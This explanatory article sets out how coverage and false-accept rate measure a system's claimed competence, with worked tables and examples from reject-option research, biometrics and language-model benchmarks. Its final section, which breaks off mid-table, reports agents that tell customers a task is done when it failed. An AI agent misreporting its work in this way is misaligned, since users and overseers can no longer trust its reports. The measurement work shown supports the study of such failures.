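# Coverage and held-out false-accept rate as measures of a system's claimed competence in unfamiliar domains

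## Background: systems that can decline, and what counts as a claim of competence

Coverage and the false-accept rate are measures for automated systems that may decline a task. Coverage is the share of all tasks that a system accepts. The false-accept rate is the share it accepts of the tasks it should have declined. An evaluator can compute both on a held-out domain, which is subject matter not used in building the system. This tests whether a system that chooses its tasks well on familiar material still does so on unfamiliar material.

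Most machine-learning models return a prediction for every input, including inputs that resemble nothing in their training data. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) surveys models that can abstain. Such a model pairs a predictor, which produces the answer, with a rejector, which determines whether the answer is returned. In medical diagnosis, for example, a doctor could review only the cases where the model abstains.

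An *item* is one question, task or candidate result given to the system. A *domain* is a family of items that share a subject, a source or a governing rule. The evaluator fixes its boundaries before testing so that nobody can redraw them afterwards to favor the items that went well. To *accept* an item is to answer it or vouch for it, and to *decline* it is to abstain. Accepting an item counts as a claim of competence on it, which is true if the result is right and false if it is wrong. "Claim" here doesn't imply that the system has beliefs, so even a ten-line script with a cut-off makes claims.

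### The four outcomes

Suppose an evaluator gives a question-answering system 100 contract-law questions and requires it to answer every one. The system answers 75% of them correctly, and this share is its *base accuracy*, written p. The evaluator then lets the system decline questions, and it answers only 50.

| | Would be right | Would be wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts | 45 (accepted and right) | 5 (accepted and wrong) | 50 |
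| Declines | 30 (declined, though it would have been right) | 20 (declined, and would have been wrong) | 50 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The five questions in the top right are false accepts, where the system claimed competence it lacked. The 30 in the bottom left are false rejects, where the system withheld a good answer. The other 65 are correct decisions, though in 20 of them the system also gave no answer.

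This system is 75% accurate when it must answer every question, 90% accurate on the questions it accepts (45 of 50), and 65% accurate in choosing whether to accept or decline. The last figure is the most misleading, because a system with the same base accuracy that accepted every question would make the right choice 75% of the time but give 25 wrong answers instead of five.

Evaluations of login systems have the same problem. In *Robust Performance Metrics for Authentication Systems*, Sugrim, Liu and colleagues reviewed thirty-five papers from 2016 to 2018 that proposed ways to tell authorised users from unauthorised ones. They point out that accuracy alone does not show which kind of user the system misclassified. A system trained and tested mostly on unauthorised users can score very high and still fail to recognise the people it is supposed to let in. Eleven of the thirty-five papers clearly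 had this flaw.

Ordinary use does not supply the numbers in the bottom row of the table, because a system that declines a question produces no answer to mark. To fill in the 30 and the 20, the evaluator has to make the system answer the declined questions in a test, and even then a right answer may be luck. To deal with this, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, had each model attempt every problem five times. They counted an open-ended mathematics problem as within the model's ability if at least one attempt succeeded, but required three successes for multiple-choice science, where guesses succeed more often. The line between the two columns is therefore partly a convention, and a stricter convention moves items from the left column to the right without any change in the system.

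### Confidence scores, thresholds and checkers

Such systems usually decide whether to accept a result by comparing a confidence score with a threshold. The *confidence score* is the system's estimate of how likely its result for an item is to be right. Rajendran and LeVine (2019), in *Accurate Layerwise Interpretable Competence Estimation*, give the usual definition for a classifier as the probability that the class it predicts for an input is the true class. The *acceptance threshold* is the score at or above which the system accepts. With a threshold of 0.80, the contract-law system answers a question about a late delivery that scores 0.91 and declines one about an unusual guarantee that scores 0.62. Answers scored 0.91 are not necessarily right 91 times in 100. The threshold only requires right answers to score higher than wrong ones. In practice this ordering is imperfect, which causes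 the five false accepts and the 30 false rejects.

A low score can have more than one cause. Hendrickx and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where the model has not captured the relation between input and answer (sometimes because the input does not determine the answer), from novelty, where the input is too unlike the training data. More data of the same sort may not reduce ambiguity. Novelty is the obvious concern in unfamiliar domains, and a rejector can detect it without using the predictor, by checking how closely an input resembles the training set. A rejector that uses the predictor's output can also catch ambiguous cases, but its reliability depends on the confidence measure it uses.

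To score a model's competence on an input, Rajendran and LeVine estimate how likely the input is to come from the same distribution as the training data. They treat the model as incompetent on any input that does not, choosing to err on the side of predicting incompetence. This causes false rejects particularly in new domains, where the score drops for items that look unlike the training data, even if the model would get them right.

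The second kind of system is a checker, which reads a result that another system produced and either vouches for it or declines to. Suppose the checker receives the 100 forced answers to the contract-law questions, 75 of them sound and 25 flawed. If it vouches for 45 of the sound answers and five of the flawed ones, its table has the same numbers as the one above. Each item is now a candidate answer instead of a question, and "would be right" means that vouching for the answer would be right. Declining to vouch for an answer is weaker than calling it wrong, since the checker may be unable to tell.

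Base accuracy, p, has a slightly different meaning here. A checker that had to vouch for everything would be right 75 times in 100, but that number measures the accuracy of the upstream system. If a better system replaced it, p would rise without any change to the checker.

In language models the two roles are closely related. Yang and colleagues borrow a distinction from earlier work between P(True), a model's assessment of an answer it has already generated, and P(IK), its prediction of whether it knows the answer at all. A model that uses P(True) is in effect checking its own drafts. Before drafting anything, their models had to choose whether to solve a problem or delegate it to a stronger system. On mathematics, one small model they trained to make this choice did about as well as a method that generated five full answers and compared them, so a claim made in advance need not be worse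 than one made after drafting.

### Where the two measures come from

Coverage is a concept from research on the reject option, which began with machines that read printed characters. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) traces the reject option to Chow (1957), who treated recognition as a statistical decision problem and assigned separate weights to errors, rejections and correct recognitions. A designer can then ask how many characters the machine should leave unread. Coverage is the share it does read. Chow and Hellman each published on the subject in 1970, and Hendrickx and colleagues cite both as early studies in a field that has recently revived.

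The false-accept rate comes from identity verification. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), semi-automated speaker recognition dates from the 1940s, and the first commercial hand and fingerprint systems from the 1970s. In *Evaluation of an Automatic Speaker-Verification System Over Telephone Lines* (1976), Bell Laboratories described a system that compared a spoken sentence with stored features of the person the speaker claimed to be. A year later, the US National Bureau of Standards' *Guidelines on Evaluation of Techniques for Automated Personal Identification* (1977) described the general procedure. The user states an identity, and the device measures the user, compares the measurement with a reference profile, and accepts or rejects the user by checking the resulting score against a preset threshold. The Bureau envisaged testing such devices with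 volunteers who would pose as other people. It defined the Imposter Pass Rate as the number of false acceptances divided by the number of imposter attempts.

The abbreviation FAR can have a different meaning in older literature. In the Bureau's guideline it stands for false *alarm* rate, the rate at which authorised people are rejected, which is the opposite error to a false accept. Current usage follows ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2021), an international standard that defines the false accept rate as the proportion of verification transactions "with false biometric claims erroneously accepted".

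The Bureau also saw that the false-accept rate depends on what counts as one attempt. If a device wrongly passes 2% of imposters on one try and lets them try again, the rate rises to roughly 4% over two tries and 6% over three, provided the tries are independent. A checker that lets another system resubmit answers until one passes has the same weakness, and a table that records only the final submission will hide it.

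When the measure is applied to question answering instead of identity checks, the items that should be rejected depend on the system being tested. An imposter should be rejected by any device, but a contract-law question belongs in the "would be wrong" column only for a system that would get it wrong. Two systems tested on the same 100 questions will therefore usually have different sets of items they should decline, and a stronger system may have very few.

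### Claims about items and claims about domains

In identity verification, a person makes the claim and a device checks it. A system that answers questions makes the claim itself, either about one item ("I can answer this") or about a whole domain ("I am competent in contract law").

The item-level claim is the easier one to define exactly. In Rajendran and LeVine's definition, the user chooses how large an error still counts as approximately correct and sets a probability threshold. The model is competent on an input if the probability that its error stays below the chosen size exceeds that threshold. For a question with one right answer, this reduces to comparing the confidence score with the acceptance threshold.

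The domain-level claim is vaguer. It could mean that the system would get most contract-law questions right, or that the answers it does give are reliable. The invented system arguably meets the second standard, since 90% of its answers are correct, but it declines half the questions. A language model can also claim expertise whether or not it has any. The claim becomes testable only when someone ties it to rates over a stated set of items. Coverage and the false-accept rate help make it testable by aggregating the item-level claims across a domain.

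A system can accurately estimate how much of a domain it can handle and still choose poorly which problems to attempt. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on explanations written by a stronger one. The small model then chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics problems itself, very close to the 81.8% it could actually solve. But only 79.0% of its individual choices were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every problem.

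Those three percentages determine how often each of the four outcomes occurred. Out of every 100 problems, the model accepted about 71.6 that it could solve and 10.8 that it could not, and it delegated 10.2 that it could solve and 7.4 that it could not. It therefore accepted nearly 11 of the roughly 18 problems it could not solve. The two kinds of mistake were almost equally common, so the share of problems it accepted was close to the share it could solve. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct choice, did better, choosing correctly 87.8% of the time.

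Conversely, a system that accepts three of 100 contract-law questions and gets all three right has made no false item-level claim, but hardly anyone would call it competent in contract law.

A system's claims differ from its developer's. When a phone unlocks for a face, that acceptance counts as an item-level claim about that face. The manufacturer states how often the phone lets in strangers. A technical specification from ISO/IEC (2019) covers how to evaluate such "false accept rate (FAR) claims" for verification systems in mobile devices. Because these claims are about a rate, no single acceptance can confirm them.

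The two are not independent, because the developer usually sets the threshold. If the developer lowers it from 0.80 to 0.60, the contract-law system will claim competence on more questions with no gain in its knowledge of contracts. Sugrim and colleagues object to results published without the threshold, because readers cannot tell whether those results reflect better discrimination or a different threshold. Seventeen of the thirty-five papers they surveyed also left out the learning algorithm's parameters.

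A developer's rate also holds only for the kind of test that produced it. The Bureau's Imposter Pass Rate covered people who gave a false name and did nothing more, and the Bureau warned that an imposter who made an effort might get through much more often. The current ISO/IEC standard, too, excludes deliberate attempts to subvert a system. Similarly, a false-accept rate measured on ordinary contract-law questions is of little use for predicting the rate on questions written to fool the system.

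## Coverage: how much the system claims

Coverage is the probability that a system accepts an item drawn at random from a domain, φ = P(accept). El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, define it using a function f, which produces the answer, and a function g, which gives the probability that the system accepts item x. Coverage is the average of g(x) over the domain's distribution of items. With a fixed confidence score and threshold, g(x) is always 1 or 0, so coverage is the share of items accepted. Values between 0 and 1 are useful for language models that sample their outputs, since such a model may accept a question on one run and decline it on the next. A question the model accepts half the time counts as half an accepted item.

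Nobody can test every item in a domain, so evaluators estimate coverage from a sample. In *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) call the accepted share of the sample the empirical coverage. The contract-law system accepted 50 of its 100 questions, so its empirical coverage is 0.50. This estimates its coverage of the whole domain, give or take about ten percentage points.

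*Correct coverage* is the share of all items that the system accepts and gets right. For the contract-law system this is 45 of 100, or 0.45, which equals its coverage multiplied by its accuracy on accepted items (0.50 × 0.90). An evaluator needs to mark only the accepted answers to calculate correct coverage, and can calculate coverage from a log without knowing any right answers.

### Why high coverage is not competence

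A system that accepts everything has 100% coverage regardless of its competence. For example, a script that answers "yes" to every contract-law question would have full coverage of those questions. El-Yaniv and Wiener treat full coverage as ordinary classification. They also note that a system can trivially avoid all errors by rejecting everything.

Correct coverage is harder to inflate, because the script gets credit only where "yes" happens to be right. But it doesn't penalize wrong answers. If the contract-law system accepted every question, its correct coverage would rise from 45% to its base accuracy of 75%, the most it can reach, even though it would accept 20 more wrong answers. Correct coverage therefore also favors accepting everything, and the wrong answers show up only in a separate count of false accepts.

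Systems with the same coverage can differ widely in reliability, as Geifman and El-Yaniv's experiments show. They took a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a large image collection, and ranked its answers by two confidence scores. One was the largest value in the network's output layer. The other measured how much the output varied when they randomly disabled parts of the network. At 60% coverage, the first score gave an error rate of 10% and the second gave more than 20%.

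In their tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, changing only the threshold raised coverage of the test images from 78.6% to 96.0%. They chose the first threshold to keep the error rate on accepted images below 1% and the second to keep it below 5%.

### The risk–coverage curve on ten items

Coverage changes with the threshold, so researchers often plot the full range. The *risk–coverage curve* shows selective risk, the share of accepted answers that are wrong, at each level of coverage. To draw one, an evaluator makes the system answer every item, sorts the answers from most to least confident, and lowers the threshold to accept one more answer at a time.

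Suppose a system answers ten questions and gets the fourth, seventh and tenth most confident answers wrong.

| Items accepted | Newest item | Coverage | Wrong so far | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 10% | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | right | 20% | 0 | 0% |
| 3 | right | 30% | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | wrong | 40% | 1 | 25.0% |
| 5 | right | 50% | 1 | 20.0% |
| 6 | right | 60% | 1 | 16.7% |
| 7 | wrong | 70% | 2 | 28.6% |
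| 8 | right | 80% | 2 | 25.0% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 2 | 22.2% |
| 10 | wrong | 100% | 3 | 30.0% |

The curve ends at 30%, the error rate when the system answers everything. It doesn't climb steadily. Going from four accepted items to six lowers the risk, because the two extra answers are right.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) defines the area under the curve as the average selective risk over all thresholds. Lower is better, and the area for the ten items is 0.167. A perfect ranking of the same answers would put the three wrong ones last, giving an area of 0.065. The difference, 0.103 when computed from the unrounded areas, is the *excess area*, which measures how far the ranking falls short of the best possible one.

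The subtraction helps because, as *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) points out, the area also depends on how accurate the model is. A weak model whose confidence scores rank its answers very well can have a larger area than a strong model whose scores rank them poorly. Geifman and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-100, a similar image set with 100 classes. Their network was wrong on about 29% of the images when it answered everything and on about 6% when it answered only the half with the highest confidence scores. With a perfect ranking, it would have made no errors until coverage passed 71%.

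*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) rewrites the area as an average over items in which each item's error has its own weight. In the ten-item example, an error in first place counts at every threshold and adds 0.293 to the area, while an error in tenth place counts only at the last threshold and adds 0.010. Confident mistakes therefore dominate the area, which is arguably desirable, but this also makes it sensitive to the order of the top few items.

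That order is sometimes arbitrary. Suppose the system gives its top four answers, one of them wrong, the same score of 0.99. No threshold can separate them, but a program that processes items one by one must still put them in some order. If it puts the wrong answer first instead of fourth, the area rises from 0.167 to 0.351, even though the system hasn't changed. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) found this flaw in an existing implementation. In another implementation, the risk dropped to zero below the lowest coverage the system could reach, which favored systems that gave many items the same top score. The revised version moves the threshold only between distinct scores and holds the risk at the lowest reachable coverage constant down to zero coverage.

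### What the area hides about the threshold in use

An area is a reasonable way to compare confidence scores before choosing a threshold. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it this way for image-captioning systems. But a deployed system runs at one threshold, and the score with the better area can perform worse there.

A second system answers the same ten questions and makes its three errors in fifth, sixth and tenth place. Its area is 0.159, slightly better than the first system's 0.167. But if both systems accept six items, the first makes one error and the second makes two. The second system's area is better because it accepts four items without a mistake at high thresholds, which doesn't help someone who runs it at 60% coverage.

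*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose the operating point. A designer can set a maximum selective risk and maximize coverage, or set a minimum coverage and minimize risk. With a maximum risk of 20%, the first system can accept six items and the second five. With a minimum coverage of 60%, the lowest risk is 16.7% for the first system and 22.2% for the second, which reaches it by accepting nine items.

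Both choices need marked answers. In a held-out domain, the evaluator must use a threshold fixed beforehand, which may fall on quite a different part of the new domain's curve. A curve drawn afterwards shows what some threshold could have achieved, but the coverage at the threshold actually used measures how much the system claims.

### Which items go in the denominator

Coverage is a fraction, and several decisions about the denominator can move it a long way.

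Suppose an evaluator tests a system on five held-out domains. The system accepts 540 of 600 questions on contract law, and none of the 100 questions on each of tax, patent, maritime and family law. Coverage is 54% averaged over items and 18% averaged over domains. The item average measures workload, meaning the share of these 1,000 questions the system will take, and depends on the mix of questions. The domain average is closer to what a claim about unfamiliar domains requires, but neither average shows that four of the five domains are at zero. With so few domains, it is easy to report all five figures.

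Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) report a similar case in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*. They set acceptance thresholds for small language models so that the error rate would stay within a limit in each group of questions as well as overall. The method worked for two of the models on ARC Challenge, a multiple-choice benchmark, but one of those two declined every question on a second benchmark, MMLU-Pro. Pooling the benchmarks would have produced a middling coverage that was accurate for neither.

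A domain with zero coverage can also drop out of the results. Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, define selective risk only where coverage is above zero, because with no accepted items the denominator is zero. An average of selective risk over the five legal domains would therefore include only contract law. Coverage and correct coverage are still defined for the other four domains, where both are zero.

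Timeouts and unparseable outputs raise a similar problem. If the evaluator drops those items, the denominator shrinks and coverage goes up. Counting them as declines preserves the denominator but mixes breakdowns with deliberate abstentions, so breakdowns are worth counting separately.

Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, tested tools that check whether the references in a bibliography are genuine. One language model, DeepSeek-R1, appeared to be undecided on 180 of 831 references, but these were failed calls to the model's server. Leaving them out gave a detection rate (the share of bad references the tool flagged) of 80.9%, while counting them as "valid" verdicts gave 64.4%. An evaluator also cannot assume that failures are random. On another set of 448 references, 151 calls to the same model failed, including the calls for all 148 bad references.

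### When a declined item becomes a verdict

Some evaluations convert each abstention into a default answer so that every item can be scored. HALLMARK shows how much the results depend on the default. Kim and colleagues tested their own rule-based tool, bibtex-updater, on 1,119 references, 606 of which were "hallucinated", meaning invented or wrong in some detail. The tool looks up each reference in databases and labels it valid, hallucinated or undecided. It reached a verdict on 86% of the references. Kim and colleagues then scored the same outputs in three ways.

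| Treatment of undecided references | Hallucinated references flagged | Genuine references wrongly flagged | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 99.2% | 5.6% | 0.971 |
| Counted as "valid" | 82.0% | 5.1% | 0.880 |
| Counted as "hallucinated" | 98.7% | 14.0% | 0.937 |

(The F1 score combines the share of hallucinated references that the tool flags with the share of its flags that are right.)

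The published rates imply that about 105 of the 154 undecided references were hallucinated. Counting the undecided references as valid turns all of those roughly 105 abstentions into misses. If a journal takes "valid" to mean that the tool has confirmed a reference is real, the share of hallucinated references it accepts is 0.8%, 18.0% or 1.3%, depending on the row. The absolute figures probably overstate the tool's performance, because Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the benchmark, but this does not affect the comparison between rows.

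The right row depends on what happens to undecided references in practice. If the journal prints everything the tool doesn't flag, an undecided reference gets through just as a "valid" one does, so 82.0% is the right figure. If an editor looks up every undecided reference by hand, leaving them out is fair, provided the coverage of 86% appears next to the result. Kim and colleagues' main comparison mixes the two conventions. It leaves out the language models' abstentions but counts their own tool's as valid, which they acknowledge favors the language models. They also report coverage, and scores that count every abstention as a flag. Without these figures, readers couldn't tell whether a tool had achieved a near-perfect score by abstaining on all but the easiest references.

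Coverage in HALLMARK measures how often a tool judges a reference either right or wrong. Counting only the references it judges right would give a lower figure. This difference matters for any checker that can give both verdicts.

An answer that sounds like an abstention may be a verdict. Abdaljalil and colleagues tested systems on scientific claims, where "not enough information" is a permitted label, and on biomedical questions, where "maybe" is. Either label is an assertion about the evidence that an evaluator can mark right or wrong. Their systems decide separately whether to abstain, and can abstain instead of answering "maybe". A system that returns "not enough information" has accepted the item, so the item counts toward coverage.

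### Other measures called coverage

In conformal prediction, a method that returns a set of possible answers instead of one, coverage is the share of cases in which the set contains the correct answer. A system that narrows a four-option question to two options has covered it if the correct option is one of them. A system that always returns all four options reaches 100% coverage without declining any questions, even if it has no information about which option is correct.

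For a retriever, the component that looks up material for another system, coverage can mean the share of queries for which it supplies the right option. If a retriever includes the relevant contract clause in its ten results for 80% of questions, a system that must choose from those results can get at most 80% right. This kind of coverage doesn't measure how many questions the system accepts, which may well be all of them.

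Coverage can also mean the number of domains in a test suite. A suite with 40 areas of law has more coverage than one with five, even before any system takes the test.

"Coverage" can have more than one meaning within a single paper. Salem and colleagues define it as the probability that the system answers, but their "group coverage gap" refers to groups of questions whose error rate exceeds the limit. They also call the first meaning "participation", which is harder to misread.

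## False-accept rate: how often the system claims wrongly

The *false-accept rate*, α = P(accept | should decline), is the probability that a system accepts an item it should decline. The *true-accept rate*, β = P(accept | should accept), is the probability that it accepts an item it should accept. Suppose for now that a system should decline exactly the items it would get wrong. The contract-law system would get 25 of its 100 questions wrong and accepts 5 of them, so α is 0.20. It accepts 45 of the 75 it would get right, so β is 0.60.

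People who rely on the system's answers usually care instead about the selective risk, R = P(wrong | accepted). For the contract-law system this is five of 50, or 0.10. Both α and R have the same five false accepts in the numerator, but the denominator of α is the number of questions the system would get wrong and the denominator of R is the number it answers, so the two can differ widely. The small mathematics model that Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on a stronger model's explanations had a false-accept rate of about 59% but a selective risk of only about 13%, because it could solve most of the problems.

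### How the same rate can mean less reliable answers

Base accuracy, p, connects the two numbers. A randomly drawn item is one the system would get right with probability p, and the system accepts such an item with probability β. With probability 1 − p the item is one it would get wrong, and it accepts that with probability α. Coverage is the sum of the two:

φ = βp + α(1 − p)

The second term is the share of all items that the system accepts and gets wrong. Dividing it by coverage gives the selective risk:

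R = α(1 − p) / φ

For the contract-law system, φ is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.50, and R is 0.05 / 0.50 = 0.10, as in the original table.

For example, a system with β = 0.9 and α = 0.1 might receive 1,000 items in a domain where it is usually right and 1,000 in a domain where it is usually wrong.

| | p = 0.9 | p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Items it would get right | 900 | 300 |
| Accepted and right | 810 | 270 |
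| Items it would get wrong | 100 | 700 |
| Accepted and wrong | 10 | 70 |
| Coverage | 82% | 34% |
| Selective risk | 1.2% | 21% |

The system separates good items from bad ones equally well in both domains, with a false-accept rate of 10% in each. But about one in 82 accepted answers is wrong in the first domain, compared with about one in five in the second. Similarly, when a disease is rare, a large share of the positive results from even a good screening test are false alarms.

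The relation is simpler in odds:

R / (1 − R) = (α / β) × (1 − p) / p

The odds that an accepted answer is wrong equal the odds that any answer is wrong, multiplied by α/β. Here α/β is 1/9, so choosing which answers to accept cuts the odds of error ninefold in either domain. But the starting odds are 21 times worse in the harder domain, at 7:3 rather than 1:9. To keep selective risk at 1.2% there without lowering β, the system would need a false-accept rate of about 0.5%. Only α = 0 gives the same selective risk whatever the base accuracy, which is one reason people find zero an attractive target.

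Both equations hold in any single domain, given the system's α and β there. The example keeps α and β fixed to isolate the effect of base accuracy. In practice, both may change when the same threshold is used in a new domain.

Given p, one can also calculate α from coverage and selective risk, since α = Rφ / (1 − p). Without p, these two measures constrain α only loosely. For example, a system that answers 50 of 100 questions and gets five wrong might have been wrong on all 50 of the questions it declined, or on none of them. Its false-accept rate could therefore be anywhere from 5/55 (9%) to 5/5 (100%).

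### Two meanings of "should decline"

So far, "an item the system should decline" has meant one that this particular system would get wrong. It can also mean an item that nobody could answer, or one outside the system's scope. In this sense, every system should decline a question about a clause that the contract doesn't contain.

Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, uses both kinds of question set in one experiment. Three small language models answered questions from retrieved passages. In one condition, no passage contained the answer. In another, Setiawan edited a passage to support a wrong answer, for example by replacing a singer's name with someone else's. Every model got the same questions in these two conditions and should have abstained on all of them. To count unnecessary abstentions, Setiawan used only the questions that a model had answered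 correctly when given good passages, so this set differs between models.

The prompt told the models to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information. They answered at most 3% of the questions when the answer was missing but 41.6% when a passage was misleading. A false-accept rate on a fixed set therefore depends heavily on what the evaluator includes. In a set that mixed the two conditions, adding questions with missing answers would lower the rate without any change in the models.

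About 3% of the answers given in the misleading condition were correct, presumably because the models had memorized the right name. Setiawan still counts these answers as failures, since the test is whether a model detects that its evidence is unreliable. Under the other meaning of "should decline", they wouldn't be false accepts.

A system's false-accept rate can vary widely depending on whether it is measured over unanswerable questions or over all the questions the system would get wrong. Suppose 200 of 1,000 questions have no answer, and the system answers 10 of them. It also answers 700 of the other 800 and gets 100 wrong. If it had answered the remaining 100, it would have got 60 wrong. Its false-accept rate on the unanswerable questions is 10 out of 200, or 5%. Over all the questions it would get wrong, the rate is 110 out of 360, or 31%.

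The conversion formula for selective risk works only with the second figure. Using 5% instead, with p as the share of answerable questions, gives a selective risk of 1.4%. The actual risk is 15%, because 100 of the 110 wrong answers are to answerable questions.

### Why a stronger system can look worse

Defining the set by what each system gets wrong makes systems hard to compare. For example, a test might have 100 questions, of which 50 are easy, 40 are obscure and ten are traps that look easy but aren't. A weak system gets the easy questions right and would get the other 50 wrong. It declines all the obscure questions but wrongly claims it can answer five of the traps. A stronger system can also answer the obscure questions, so it would be wrong only on the ten traps, and it wrongly claims it can answer four of them.

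| | Weak system | Strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Would get wrong | 50 | 10 |
| Accepts and gets wrong | 5 | 4 |
| False-accept rate | 10% | 40% |
| Accepts and gets right | 45 | 86 |
| Coverage | 50% | 90% |
| Selective risk | 10% | 4.4% |

The strong system gives more right answers and fewer wrong ones, yet its false-accept rate is four times as high. Because it learned the obscure material, the rate's denominator no longer includes 40 questions that were easy to decline. It includes only the questions that are hardest to recognise as ones the system should decline.

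One remedy is to compare the systems on the questions both would get wrong. Here those are the ten traps, where the rates are 50% and 40%. However, adding a third system changes the common set. A second remedy is to divide false accepts by all 100 questions, which gives 5% and 4%. That denominator is the same for every system, but a system that declines everything gets a perfect score, so the figure should be reported with coverage. A fixed set of unanswerable questions also allows a fair comparison, but it leaves out mistakes on ordinary questions, which may be most of the mistakes.

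### Facts that language models don't know

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models answer questions that they fail to get right. The benchmark, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, originally had 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. An automated system using OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. The models had no search tools and were instructed that admitting ignorance was better than a wrong answer. Another model graded each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For example, "25" was partially correct if the reference answer was 24.8.

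The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is

incorrect / (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

The hallucination rate resembles α for items the system would get wrong, but its denominator treats every declined question as one the model would have missed, although it might have got some right. For the contract-law system, the formula gives five in 55, or 9%, whereas the false-accept rate is 20%. The hallucination rate is therefore a lower limit on α, however one classifies partially correct answers. It also falls when a model declines questions it could have answered, so excessive caution improves the score.

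The benchmark counts declined questions as not correct, so its "accuracy" is correct coverage. Combined with the hallucination rate, it gives a rough measure of how reliable a model's answers were. In 2025, GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a smaller model from Anthropic, had an accuracy of 16% and a hallucination rate of 26%. GPT-5 therefore gave about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions, and Haiku gave about 22.

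Haiku was far better than GPT-5 at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly. But it could answer so many fewer questions correctly that about 58% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 56% for GPT-5, excluding partially correct answers.

The name "hallucination rate" makes it easy to mistake the figure for selective risk. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* reported in April 2026 that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy of any model, 57%, and a hallucination rate of 86%. The 86% applies only to the questions it didn't get right. Together, the two figures imply that it answered about 37 in every 100 questions wrongly, so its selective risk, the share of its answers that were wrong, was about 39%.

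In October 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed AA-Omniscience questions that had become too easy or were already public, added new ones and corrected faulty ones. The new version has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. At the start of November, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* leaderboard, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. Around April, Grok 4.20 had the lowest listed rate on the older questions, at 17%.

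These rates aren't comparable across versions. Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'* reported a 15% rate for Argon at launch, before the update, so the later 4% isn't evidence that the model improved.

Argon's 4% could understate α, since almost all its responses that weren't correct were abstentions or partial answers. But even if it had got half of those right, its false-accept rate would still be under 8% (four in 52).

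The most accurate model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a much higher hallucination rate. It answered 68% of the questions correctly, and its net score, the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, was 46. It therefore answered about 22% wrongly, which implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%, which implies that it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong. Carbon's selective risk was thus about 7%, against 24% for Fable 5.1. Someone who can check every answer might still prefer Fable 5.1 because it got more questions right.

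A system can have a low false-accept rate without knowing much. On an earlier version of the leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed a very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, with the lowest hallucination rate, 1%. Even the net score favors abstention: a model that declined every question would score zero, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge would have placed it fourth among the 36 models they tested.

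### Contract clauses that aren't there

Tekin (2026), in *Abstention Errors and Segment Support in CUAD*, measured false accepts on a fixed set of 102 contracts. They come from CUAD, a collection in which experts have marked 41 categories of information, such as the governing law or a promise not to disparage the other party. Tekin tested one publicly available model, a small language model of an older type, asking it one question per category for each contract, 4,182 in all. For 2,938 of these questions, the experts had found no relevant passage, so the correct response was to return nothing. The model returned text for 1,335 of the 2,938, a false-accept rate of 45.4% (95% interval 43.3% to 47.9%).

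Tekin's choice of thresholds explains part of this. For each category, Tekin used the highest threshold that found at least 90% of the relevant passages in a separate set of 62 contracts, with no limit on false accepts. In 12 categories no threshold reached 90%, so Tekin used the lowest one available. With these thresholds, in six of the 41 categories the model returned text for every contract that lacked the clause, including all 95 contracts without a non-disparagement clause. A designer who cared more about false accepts could have chosen higher thresholds and missed more real clauses, so the 45.4% describes this model with these settings.

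The false-accept rate for source-code escrow (an arrangement for a third party to hold a program's code) was 0%. The 62 contracts contained no example of it, so Tekin had nothing to set a threshold with, and the model returned nothing for any test contract. It therefore also missed all five relevant passages in the one contract that had them. Two other categories, the document's name and its parties, appear in every test contract, so there are no items the model should decline and their false-accept rates are undefined.

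The count also depends on whether the evaluator treats each question or each passage as one accept. The model returned 19,562 passages for the 1,335 questions it should have left blank, or nearly 15 per question, and these made up 64% of all the passages it returned. A lawyer would review the passages one at a time, so the rate per question understates how much of the work is wasted.

Tekin acknowledges correcting the scoring and reselecting the thresholds after seeing the original results. Tekin also acknowledges that the model's training data may have overlapped with the contracts used to set the thresholds. The 45.4% is a reasonable measurement of one model on published test data, but it doesn't show how a model would perform on contracts that were certainly new to it.

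### Agents that report success after failing

An agent, a system that carries out a task through a series of actions, claims competence when it reports that the task is done. The report is a false accept if the task isn't done. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) calls this "false success" and measures it in two collections of agent runs, using programs that check the actual outcome.

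The larger collection has 9,876 runs from tau2-bench, a simulation of customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Agents from eight model families handled requests such as changing a flight or issuing a refund. They failed in 1,730 runs. Advani searched the last message of each failed run for wording that claimed success or admitted failure.

| Last message of a failed run | Runs | Share of failures |
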